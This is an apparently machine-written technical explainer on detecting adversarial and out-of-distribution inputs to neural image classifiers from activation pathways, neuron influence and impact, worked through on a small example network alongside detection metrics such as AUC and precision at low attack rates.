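# Detecting adversarial and anomalous inputs from neuron activation pathways in neural classifiers

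## Neural classifiers, abnormal inputs and how a detector is scored

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or software files, into a fixed list of classes. It consists of neurons, simple units that each combine many numbers into one. Training on labelled examples sets the strength of the connections between them. The trained classifier returns a class for every input of the right size, including inputs that belong to none of the listed classes and inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. Its output may not show that these inputs are abnormal.

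Researchers have therefore built detectors, which are separate programs that flag inputs whose classification is unreliable. One family of detectors examines activations inside the network for unusual activation pathways. An activation pathway is the set of neurons and connections that carried the prediction. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) compared the pathways of altered and unaltered images. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) recorded each input's activations as a graph and trained a second neural network to classify the graphs.

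### Inside the network

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When the sum is negative, the neuron is inactive and contributes nothing to later layers, so different inputs activate different neurons even though the weights are fixed after training.

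Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all of them. In a convolutional layer, the standard type for images, each neuron receives only a small patch, and a group of neurons called a channel applies the same weights to different patches. Some methods treat a channel as one unit. Ben Hmida and Khan do this in convolutional layers and treat neurons individually only in fully connected layers, while Qiu and colleagues keep every neuron and connection separate.

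The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Many papers also report a confidence, which comes from rescaling the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A prediction with high confidence can still be wrong.

### Kinds of abnormal input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network classified the panda as a gibbon.

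An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or category than the training data, such as a handwritten letter given to a classifier trained only on digits. If the category is new, none of the classifier's labels is correct. A corrupted input is one degraded by noise, blur, fog or a poor sensor. One of the labels is correct for it, and the classifier may still choose that label.

Inputs with a backdoor trigger rely on an attacker having tampered with the network's training. The attacker typically adds training images that carry a small pattern and a label of the attacker's choosing, and the network learns to return that label whenever the pattern appears. The input may be an ordinary photograph with a sticker in the corner, and the network processes it just as it was trained to.

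Papers draw these lines in different places. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on out-of-distribution detection, reserves the term for new classes and counts a known class in odd lighting or poor quality as normal, because the classifier should handle it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also includes changes of background and sensor, and puts adversarial perturbations in the same group. A detector that flags a foggy photograph of a known class is therefore wrong under the first definition and right under the second. The distinction also matters when choosing a detection method. *TASTE* (2026) points out that adversarial examples can stay close to the training data in pixel space while causing severe errors. A detector that is good at spotting foreign images may therefore miss them.

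### Attacks and the perturbation budget

Most attacks have a perturbation budget, ε, which limits how far the altered input x′ can be from the original x. This limit usually applies to the largest change in any single input value (the max norm). The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes it as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, with every value of x′ still between 0 and 1. Other attacks measure the straight-line distance between the two inputs (the L2 norm) or count the altered pixels (L0).

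Small changes to an input can fool a classifier because their effects add up. If a neuron has n incoming weights of average size m, and an attacker moves each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the neuron's sum grows by ε·m·n, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the sum grows by 1.0, a hundred times the change to any one input value.

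Five attacks recur in the detection literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every input value by the full budget in one step, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues described in 2017, takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each.
- AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs several different attacks in turn without hand-tuned settings.
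- Carlini–Wagner, from 2016, searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class, most often measured by the L2 norm.
- Square, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), alters square patches at random and keeps the alterations that help; it needs the class scores but no access to the weights.

The FGSM formula is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)). Here θ is the classifier's weights, and J is the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse on the true class y. The gradient ∇ₓJ is the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method to be fast, not to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

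Attack budgets vary so much that results are hard to compare. Ben Hmida and Khan allow changes of up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with pixel values between 0 and 1. That is about 76 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, compared with roughly one for the panda. They call this budget relatively strong and chose it as a stress test. A larger budget makes the classifier easier to attack, but it also gives a detector more disturbance to find.

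### Thresholds, detection rates and AUC

A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. High scores usually mean "abnormal", but Qiu and colleagues score similarity to normal pathways and flag low values, which is equivalent to reversing the score's sign. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of abnormal inputs that trigger the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that trigger it.

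Choosing the threshold requires only normal data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) fix a tolerable false positive rate α and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on normal inputs. With α = 1% and 1,000 normal inputs, ten score above the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses an α of 2%, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses 5%.

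A detector's false-alarm rate may not hold on different data. Tehabsim and colleagues study detectors that use the internal signals of language models to catch malicious prompts. This task differs from image classification, but the statistics are the same. They set one detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, and the same threshold gave 23.6% on prompts from real chatbot users.

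AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one. A detector that performs at chance has an AUC of 0.5. For example, if four normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four abnormal inputs score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the abnormal input scores higher in 13 of the 16 normal-abnormal pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. With these scores, a threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four abnormal inputs and raises one false alarm.

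The AUC averages over every threshold, but most thresholds would produce too many false alarms to be usable. In the NeuroTrace experiments, the detector reached an AUC of 0.9945 against FGSM and 0.9968 against an attack from AutoAttack. At a false positive rate of 1% the order reversed, and the detector caught 91% of the FGSM images and 89% of the others. These percentages are rough because the test contained only 200 normal images, so a 1% rate means two false alarms. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend computing the area only up to a false positive rate that a user could tolerate.

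### When attacks are rare

Neither AUC nor the two rates give the chance that a particular alarm is genuine. That chance, the precision, also depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 90. The other 999,900 inputs set off 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of 10,089 alarms are genuine, about 0.9%.

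Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share to only 1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a site logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions. Even with perfect detection, it needs a false alarm rate of around one in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms are real.

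A test set with equal numbers of normal and attacked inputs overstates the precision a detector would have where attacks are rare. Against FGSM, NeuroTrace has a precision of 96%, measured on 200 normal and 200 attacked images. The reported figures correspond to 195 attacks caught and 8 false alarms, a false positive rate of 4%. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 0.24%. Test sets with a high share of attacks are common in other fields too. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations in their own field and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

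The attack rate in practice is seldom known. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible rates, and notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the share of attacks among the inputs checked. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate might be useful for a bank vault but not for a photo-sharing site, where attacks would likely make up a much smaller share of inputs.

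### Attackers who know about the detector

All these numbers also depend on what the attacker knows. A fixed attack targets only the classifier and does not account for the detector. An adaptive attack targets both by searching, within the same budget, for a change that produces the wrong class and keeps the detection score below the threshold. Whether an attack is fixed or adaptive is separate from how much access it has to the classifier. PGD uses the classifier's weights (a white-box attack) and Square uses only its outputs (a black-box attack), but both are fixed attacks when they do not account for the detector.

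*GraphRectify* (2026), a study of detectors built on intermediate activations, notes that adaptive attacks have often bypassed detectors that looked reliable against fixed attacks. *Learning to Verify* reports substantially higher bypass rates for the confidence-based and feature-based detectors it attacked directly than for its own. Arp and colleagues advise assuming an adaptive adversary in most security settings, and they judged the threat model at least partly inappropriate in more than half of the 30 security papers they reviewed. Ben Hmida and Khan acknowledge that they tested no adaptive attack. Their high AUCs are evidence that ordinary attacks disturb the activations, but they don't show that an attacker couldn't avoid disturbing them.

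### The example network

A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes is small enough to work through by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(4·x2 − 1)
- score A = h1 + h2
- score B = h2 + 2·h3

The first input below is a normal member of class A. The second is the same input after an attack, and its true class is still A. The third is a normal member of class B.

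| Input | (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score A | Score B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | A |
| Attacked A | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | B |
| Normal B | (0.2, 1.0) | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 6.2 | B |

The attack is an FGSM step with ε = 0.2. Because h2 adds equally to both scores, A's lead over B is h1 − 2·h3. At the normal A input h3 is inactive, so the lead depends on h1 alone and shrinks when x1 falls or x2 rises. FGSM lowers x1 and raises x2 by 0.2 each. During the step h3 becomes active, and its double weight in score B accounts for most of the drop in A's lead. An ε of 0.12 is enough to make the two scores equal, and any larger value flips the prediction.

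The class scores are of little help in detecting the attack. B leads by 0.8 on the attacked input, the same margin by which A led before the attack. The normal B has a much larger margin, 6.0, but a detector that flagged every margin of 0.8 or less would also flag the normal A. The remaining question is whether the three hidden activations in the middle of the table can show that the second input is not a normal B.

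## What an activation pathway is and how it is extracted

Comparing those activations requires a rule to decide which neurons and connections belong to an input's pathway. Researchers have used several rules, which can produce different pathways for the same input.

The idea comes from program profiling, which records the blocks of code a program executes during a run. When the program chooses between two branches, only one runs, so the record shows which code could have produced the result. Qiu and colleagues applied this to classifiers by treating neurons as the blocks and connections as the steps between them.

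A neural network has no such branches, however. It computes every neuron for every input, and a neuron with an activation of 0.001 enters the calculation just as one with an activation of 3 does. Unlike the code a program ran, the neurons that carried a prediction can't simply be recorded, so researchers have to choose a criterion for identifying them. Four criteria are in use: whether a neuron is active, whether it belongs to a small group that can produce the prediction alone, whether it supplies a large part of the predicted class's score, and whether a signal from a particular pixel reaches it.

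### Every active neuron

The simplest pathway contains every neuron with a non-zero activation. With ReLU neurons, it is a list of ones and zeros, one entry per neuron. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the activation pattern. Extracting it takes one ordinary run of the classifier, with no settings to tune.

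As long as the pattern of active neurons stays the same, each class score is a linear function of the input. On the normal A input in the example network, h1 and h2 are active, and score B is x1 + x2 − 1. On the attacked input, all three neurons are active, and score B is x1 + 9·x2 − 3. The attack moved the input across a boundary into a region where score B rises nine times as fast with x2. A normal B input activates h2 and h3 but not h1, so the attacked input's pattern matches neither normal pattern.

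The activation pattern does not record how large an activation is or what it feeds into. On the attacked input, h1 is active, but its only connection goes to score A, so it adds nothing to the score of the predicted class. An inference provenance graph, described in a later section, also records the size of each activation.

### The smallest subset that preserves the prediction

Keeping only the strongest activations can still select neurons that are irrelevant to the classification. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran a 101-layer classifier on a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball. The most strongly activated neuron responded to the ball, which does not help identify the breed.

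They therefore built AEVis, a visual analysis tool that searches for what they call a datapath: the smallest set of neurons that gives the same prediction without the rest. The set Nₛ, chosen from all neurons N, minimises

(p(x) − p(x; Nₛ))² + λ·|Nₛ|²,

where p(x) is the full network's prediction for input x, p(x; Nₛ) is the prediction from the chosen neurons only, and |Nₛ| is how many there are. The number λ sets how heavily size counts against a candidate.

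For the attacked input in the example network, let p = 1.4, the score for B, and let λ = 0.1. Keeping only h3 gives a score of 1.2 and a total penalty of 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14. Keeping h2 as well restores the score to 1.4 but raises the size penalty to 0.4, so the datapath is {h3}. A normal B has the same datapath and the same total penalty, since h3 contributes 6.0 of its score of 6.2.

Trying every subset is impossible in a real network, because n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. Liu and colleagues therefore searched one layer at a time, chose whole channels instead of single neurons, and let each channel take any weight between 0 and 1. They also multiplied each channel's activation by the gradient of the prediction to estimate the effect of turning the channel down, so they computed the gradients only once. Because they left the other layers intact while searching each one, the combined selections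 may not preserve the prediction.

On the sheepdog photograph, this procedure left out the ball. The top five channels included detectors for the dog's ears and head, and one that responded to white stripes with dark edges. The stripe detector looked like a mistake until the researchers examined more sheepdogs and noticed the white strip between their eyes. The example is persuasive, but it is a single image interpreted after the fact.

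Also in 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, found their subsets by learning a set of gates for each image. A gate is a number that multiplies the output of one channel. A gate of 0 switches the channel off, and a gate of 1 leaves it alone. With gₖ as the gate on channel k, the gates minimise

L(f(x), f(x; g)) + γ·Σₖ|gₖ|, with every gₖ ≥ 0.

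L is the cross-entropy, which grows as the gated network's class probabilities f(x; g) move away from the original ones f(x). The second term pushes gates towards zero, and Wang and colleagues set its weight γ to 0.05. The classifier's own weights do not change. For each image the procedure is as follows:

1. Set every gate to 1, so that the network behaves as usual.
2. Adjust all the gates slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and cut off any value outside the range 0 to 10.
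3. Repeat this for 30 steps.
4. Keep the gates with the lowest objective among the steps where the top class was still the original one. If there is no such step, reset every gate to 1.

The procedure does not use the true label, so it also works on images the classifier gets wrong. Gates can exceed 1 because the remaining channels may have to compensate for the missing ones.

On VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, the routing paths contained 13.51% of the channels on average. Greedy pruning by activation strength, which also had to keep the top class, retained 88.77%. Wang and colleagues then switched off channels on the routing paths in the otherwise intact network. Removing the most important 1% of each path, about 0.13% of all channels, cut accuracy by 33.84%, and removing the whole path reduced it to nearly zero. The network clearly depends on these channels, but this does not show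 that it could do without the others in normal operation.

Wang and colleagues also used the gate values to detect attacks. In the early layers, an attacked image's gates resembled those of the original image, but in later layers they came to resemble those of images in the class it was mistaken for. A separate classifier trained on the gates reached an AUC of 0.905 with one training image per class and 0.919 with five.

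All of those test attacks were targeted: the attacker chose the wrong class in advance. The target classes were a random reshuffling of the original classes. Wang and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because these mostly end in a similar class. When an attack changed the prediction from tabby cat to "tiger cat", the gates hardly diverged. An attacker who will accept any wrong class is therefore likely to produce the cases that are hardest to detect with this method.

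A subset that preserves the prediction may also not be unique. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended AEVis in a paper of the same title, *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, and replaced the squared size penalty with λ·|Nₛ|. Every neuron adds λ to this linear penalty, whereas the k-th neuron adds λ(2k − 1) to the squared one. They then learned the channel weights by gradient descent, much as Wang and colleagues had done.

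Extraction from a six-layer classifier produced two datapaths of nearly equal quality for the same photograph of a deer, each with a different channel for detecting the deer's head. When a network has duplicate channels like these, the choice between them is partly random, so two images can appear to take different paths when they do not.

Cao and colleagues reduced this randomness by extracting the paths in sequence and penalising each new path for its distance from those already found. The method suits an analyst comparing an attacked image with its original. A detector does not have the original, so it cannot apply the penalty in that form.

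### The effective path

The effective path of Qiu and colleagues requires no search over subsets and no learning. It starts at the predicted class and works backwards, keeping at each neuron only the inputs that supply most of its value. For a neuron p, it selects the smallest set K of incoming connections for which

Σₖ∈K nₖ·wₖ,ₚ ≥ θ·nₚ.

Here nₖ is the activation arriving from neuron k, wₖ,ₚ is the weight on the connection, and nₚ is the sum in neuron p before the ReLU. The share θ is usually 0.5. The extraction has four steps:

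1. Put the predicted class, and no other class, in the path.
2. Multiply each activation that reaches it by its weight, rank the products, and keep the largest ones until they add up to at least θ·nₚ.
3. Add those connections, and the neurons they come from, to the path.
4. Treat each added neuron in the same way, layer by layer, back to the input.

In a convolutional layer, step 2 ranks only the inputs in the neuron's own patch. Many connections in the layer share the same weight, so Qiu and colleagues record connections and weights separately.

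For the attacked input, the score for B is 1.4, and half of that is 0.7. The product from h3 is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is enough alone. The sum in h3 is 0.6, and x2 supplies 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, again enough alone. The path therefore runs from x2 through h3 to B. The same calculation for all three inputs gives:

| Input | Active neurons | Products reaching the predicted class | Effective path (θ = 0.5) |
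|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | h1, h2 | h1: 0.8, h2: 0.2 | x1 → h1 → A |
| Attacked A | h1, h2, h3 | h2: 0.2, h3: 1.2 | x2 → h3 → B |
| Normal B | h2, h3 | h2: 0.2, h3: 6.0 | x2 → h3 → B |

The attacked input has the same effective path as a normal input of class B, even though its activation pattern is different. The neuron that distinguishes the two, h1, has no connection to B, so a path traced back from B cannot include it at any θ. Qiu and colleagues partly compensate for this by also tracing a path from the second-ranked class, which is often the true class of an attacked image.

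A higher θ can separate the two inputs. At θ = 0.9, the selected products must sum to 1.26 for the attacked input, so h2 joins its path. For a normal B they must sum to 5.58, and h3 alone is still enough. The paths now differ by h2, but this is a poor basis for separating the inputs because h2 adds equally to both class scores and had no influence on which class won.

The path in this example includes no connections with negative products, because the positive products reach the required share first. On the normal A input, x2 lowers h1 by 0.2 and is left out. An attack that worked mainly by suppressing neurons might therefore show up in the effective path only as missing connections.

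Qiu and colleagues detected Carlini–Wagner attacks almost equally well with any θ from 0.5 to 1.0. Detection began to decline at 0.3, where the paths were about a tenth the size of those at 1.0. With θ = 0.5, the combined paths of all training images covered 20.5% of the connections in AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, and 22.2% in the 50-layer ResNet-50. Accuracy fell as soon as the researchers began to switch off parts of the path.

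They also measured how long each method takes for one image:

| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical data routing paths | 106.4 s | 406.3 s |
| Effective path, all layers | 1.43 s | 68.32 s |
| Effective path, last layers only | 0.43 s | 0.83 s |

Extracting the full effective path was about 74 times as fast as extracting the routing path on AlexNet, but only six times as fast on ResNet-50. Processing a million training images one after another would take about 790 days at 68.32 seconds each, and less than ten days at 0.83 seconds each. These timings come from the developers of the faster method, but the gap on AlexNet is too large to be explained by minor differences in implementation. Partial extraction appears to reduce detection little, since on AlexNet using more than the last three layers did not improve detection for any kind of abnormal input except random images,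 which needed a fourth layer.

### Pathways from single pixels

In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) trace pathways forwards from the input. Each pathway leads from one pixel to one feature map, the grid of activations that a channel produces. They applied the method to VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

The calculation follows a single pixel's signal through the network. At each convolutional layer, it multiplies the signal by the layer's grid of weights, rotated by 180 degrees. The rotation is necessary because a convolution normally combines a patch of inputs into one neuron, while this calculation spreads one input over all the neurons that receive it. The signal then passes only through neurons that were active when the network classified the image and, at pooling layers, which shrink the grid, only through the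 positions that the pooling kept. A further mask can restrict the signal to the feature maps that matter most for the classification.

The result is an intensity for every pair of pixel and feature map. The pixels with the strongest pathways to a feature map form a region of the image, and the method records the fraction of the image that this region covers. VGG-16 has 5,696 feature maps in its 18 convolutional and pooling layers, so each image becomes a list of 5,696 fractions, which Lyu and colleagues call its portion-hot representation.

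They compared these lists for 400 groups of three CIFAR-10 images: an original, its FGSM-attacked version, and a genuine image from the class that the classifier assigned to the attacked version. A group might contain a deer, the same deer altered so that the classifier labels it an aeroplane, and a real aeroplane. The attacked image's list was further from the genuine image's list than the original's was, even though the classifier put the attacked and genuine images in the same class. The differences between the three kinds of distance were statistically significant (F = 98.7, against a critical value of 3.0).

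This is evidence that FGSM images do not simply reproduce the pathways of their new class. It is weaker evidence that a detector would work, because a difference between group averages does not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Rotated and cropped images also stayed closer to their originals than to the class they were mistaken for, so the mismatch is not specific to attacks.

The intensities are also hard to interpret because Lyu and colleagues add 1 to every weight so that the signal grows from layer to layer. A weight of −0.2, which would reduce a neuron's sum, becomes 0.8 and strengthens the pathway. If most weights are small compared with 1, the intensities depend much more on which neurons were active than on the learned weights.

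### The objection to pruned pathways

Pruning finds a pathway by switching neurons off and checking whether the output stays the same. Khakzar and colleagues objected that the remaining neurons can reproduce the network's output without being the ones that originally produced it. Switching off one neuron changes the sums in later layers, so a neuron that was inactive on the original input may become active and make up for the lost contribution.

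Adding one neuron to the example network shows the effect. Let h4 = ReLU(h2 − h1), and let it feed score A with a weight of 4. On the normal A input, h2 − h1 is −0.6, so h4 is inactive and the scores are still 1.0 and 0.2. If h1 is switched off, h4 rises to 0.2 and contributes 0.8 to score A, exactly what h1 had contributed. The two-neuron sets {h1, h2} and {h2, h4} therefore both reproduce the scores exactly. An objective based only on output and size rates the two sets equally, even though h4 was inactive in the original classification.

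Khakzar and colleagues tested how often this happens on VGG-16, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and keeping 10% of the neurons each time. They first wrote a pruning algorithm designed to cause the problem. It repeatedly removed the least relevant neuron among those still active, so the inactive neurons stayed in the network and could become active later. About 69% of the neurons in its final pathways had been inactive on the original image. The figure was about 8% for the gates of Wang and colleagues when every gate started at 1. Starting the gates at random values moved the pathways further from the originally active neurons.

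They also generated images that produced the strongest output when only the neurons on a given pathway were active. For a photograph of figs, pathways chosen by each neuron's contribution yielded recognisable figs even with 98% of the neurons excluded. Most pruned pathways yielded something like noise, again except for those found with gates that started at 1.

The 69% figure shows that the pruning criterion can fail badly, but nobody proposed that algorithm as a detector. The 8% figure is the relevant one for the published routing paths, since Wang and colleagues started their gates at 1. Khakzar and colleagues accept that this starting point explains why the earlier work found meaningful pathways. The method's success therefore depends on the gates' initial value, which is not part of its objective.

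To fix this, they select neurons by contribution. The simpler version scores each neuron by |a·∂Φ/∂a|, its activation a multiplied by the gradient of the output Φ with respect to it, and keeps the highest-scoring neurons in the whole network. The other version, based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, which took 50 runs of the network per image. Both give an inactive neuron a score of zero. To build an approximate network from the pathway, Khakzar and colleagues hold the excluded neurons at their original activations instead of setting them to zero, so no inactive neuron can become active.

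To check that these pathways reflect what the network uses, they removed the pixels that the pathways marked as important, retrained the classifier on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the removed pixels mattered more. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574 for integrated gradients on neurons and 0.741 for integrated gradients on pixels. Grad-CAM, an established method for locating important image regions, scored 0.584. Contribution-based pathways are a good guide to important pixels, but only slightly better than Grad-CAM.

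The objection applies most directly to critical data routing paths and to the 2020 version of AEVis, which learns its channel weights in a similar way, although Khakzar and colleagues did not test AEVis. The 2018 version has the same kind of objective, but in practice it avoids the problem because its shortcut scores each channel by activation times gradient. A completely inactive channel scores zero, so the size penalty removes it. The activation pattern excludes inactive neurons by definition. The effective path uses the activations of the unaltered network, where an inactive neuron contributes nothing, and the pixel pathways mask inactive neurons.

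None of these tests involved detecting attacks. A detector can work with an unfaithful pathway if normal and attacked inputs produce reliably different ones, so the objection does not invalidate the AUCs that Wang and colleagues reported. But it does weaken their explanation that attacked images are misclassified because they take a different route through the network.

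## Neuron influence and neuron impact

A pathway records which neurons took part in a prediction, and influence and impact measure how much each one contributed. Influence is how strongly the output responds to a neuron on a given input, and researchers calculate it from gradients or from relevance passed back through the network. Impact is how much removing or replacing the neuron's activation changes the output.

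Few papers keep to this distinction, and the same word can refer to quite different calculations:

- Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations*, define neuron influence as a neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the predicted class's confidence. They sometimes write "impact" for what appears to be the same quantity.
- Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, measure influence by relevance, a share of the output that each layer passes back to the one before.
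- Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, assign influence to connections. It is the strongest signal that a connection carries into the next layer.
- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, score the influence of a whole set of neurons jointly, with one neuron from each layer.
- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measure how far an attack moves a neuron's activation, and call this its sensitivity.
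- Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, calculate a contribution for every path from input to output and add these up to get a neuron's contribution.

Neither the connection influence of Das and colleagues nor sensitivity uses the class scores, so a connection or neuron can rank highly on these measures without affecting the prediction.

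### Calculating influence

The cheapest measure of influence is gradient times activation, a · ∂y/∂a, where a is the neuron's activation and y is the output of interest. The product estimates how much of y would disappear if a fell to zero and the gradient stayed the same. In the example network, the results depend on which output y stands for:

| Input | Output y | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
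| Normal A | Score A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attacked A | Score B | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Normal B | Score B | 0 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Attacked A | B's lead over A | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Normal B | B's lead over A | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

When influence is measured on score B, the attacked input differs from the normal B input only in the size of h3's influence. Measuring influence on B's lead over A also shows a difference in h1, which still pushes the attacked input towards its true class.

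Using the confidence instead of the score can reverse the order. The confidence flattens out as it approaches 1, so its gradient there is tiny. If softmax converts the scores to confidences, B's confidence is 0.69 on the attacked input and 0.998 on the normal B. The influence of h3 on that confidence is then 0.26 for the attacked input and 0.015 for the normal B, although h3 is five times as active on the normal B. Chen and colleagues use confidence, so their influence values partly reflect how high the confidence is.

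Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the neurons that fed into it, then repeats the division in each earlier layer. The version that Nwaigwe and colleagues use passes the following relevance from neuron k back to neuron i:

Rᵢₖ = Rₖ · (α · aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺ − β · aᵢwᵢₖ⁻ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁻), with α − β = 1.

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a weight. A small number ε in each denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the next layer.

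The settings α and β determine how much weight negative contributions get. On the normal A input, h1 has a relevance of 0.8 for score A. Its inputs are x1, which adds 1.0, and x2, which subtracts 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0, x1 gets the whole 0.8 and x2 gets nothing. With α = 2 and β = 1, x1 gets 1.6 and x2 gets −0.8. Both divisions add up to 0.8, but the second gives x2 half as much weight as x1, although its effect was a fifth as large. Nwaigwe and colleagues list ε as 2 and α as 10⁻⁷, but these values are probably swapped.

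Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2018, accumulates the gradient while the input changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input:

conductance of a = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂a) · (∂a/∂t) dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. In practice, a sum over perhaps 64 steps replaces the integral, and each step needs its own gradient calculation. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the baseline. Gradient times activation doesn't always add up to this difference. For the inputs of the attacked example, it gives 0.8 for x1 and 3.6 for x2, a total of 4.4, although the score is only 1.4. Accumulating gradients along the path from a baseline of (0, 0) gives 0.13 and 1.27, which add up to 1.4.

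### Calculating impact

The simplest measure of a neuron's impact is removal, which sets its activation a to zero, recalculates the output y and takes the difference, y(a) − y(0). Replacement sets the activation to some other value r, so the difference is y(a) − y(r). Common choices for r are the neuron's average activation and its activation on a comparison input.

The measured impact can depend heavily on the replacement value. On the attacked input, removing h3 by setting it to zero lowers score B from 1.4 to 0.2, an impact of 1.2. Replacing it with 3, its value on the normal B input, raises the score to 6.2, an impact of −4.8. Zero is also an unusual value for a neuron that is active on nearly every input, so removing such a neuron measures the network's behavior in a state it may never otherwise reach.

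Sensitivity compares a clean input with its attacked copy. For N such pairs, Zhang and colleagues define the sensitivity of a neuron as

σ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖a(xᵢ) − a(xᵢ′)‖₁,

where xᵢ is a clean image and xᵢ′ is the attacked version. They treat a convolutional channel as one neuron, and the double bars mean that they add up the absolute differences over all its positions. For the normal A input and its attacked copy in the example network, the sensitivities are 0.4 for h1, 0 for h2 and 0.6 for h3.

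A deployed detector cannot compute a neuron's sensitivity for a new input because it has only one image, not both the clean and adversarial versions. Before deployment, however, developers can generate attacks on clean images, calculate each neuron's sensitivity, and use the results to choose which neurons the detector should monitor.

### Where the measures disagree

For the hidden neurons of the example network, gradient times activation, removal and conductance from a baseline of (0, 0) all give the same numbers, because each class score is a weighted sum of the hidden activations. Differences appear when there is another ReLU, or anything else that bends, between the neuron and the output. Two small functions show how:

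| Function | Neuron | Gradient × activation | Removal | Conductance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = ReLU(h − 1), h = 2 | h | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y = min(1, a + b), a = b = 1 | a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y = min(1, a + b), a = b = 1 | b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first function, h is 2 and y is 1. The gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives 2, twice the output. This estimate is too high because it applies the same gradient to all of h, but y stays at zero until h passes 1. Removal and conductance both account for this flat part.

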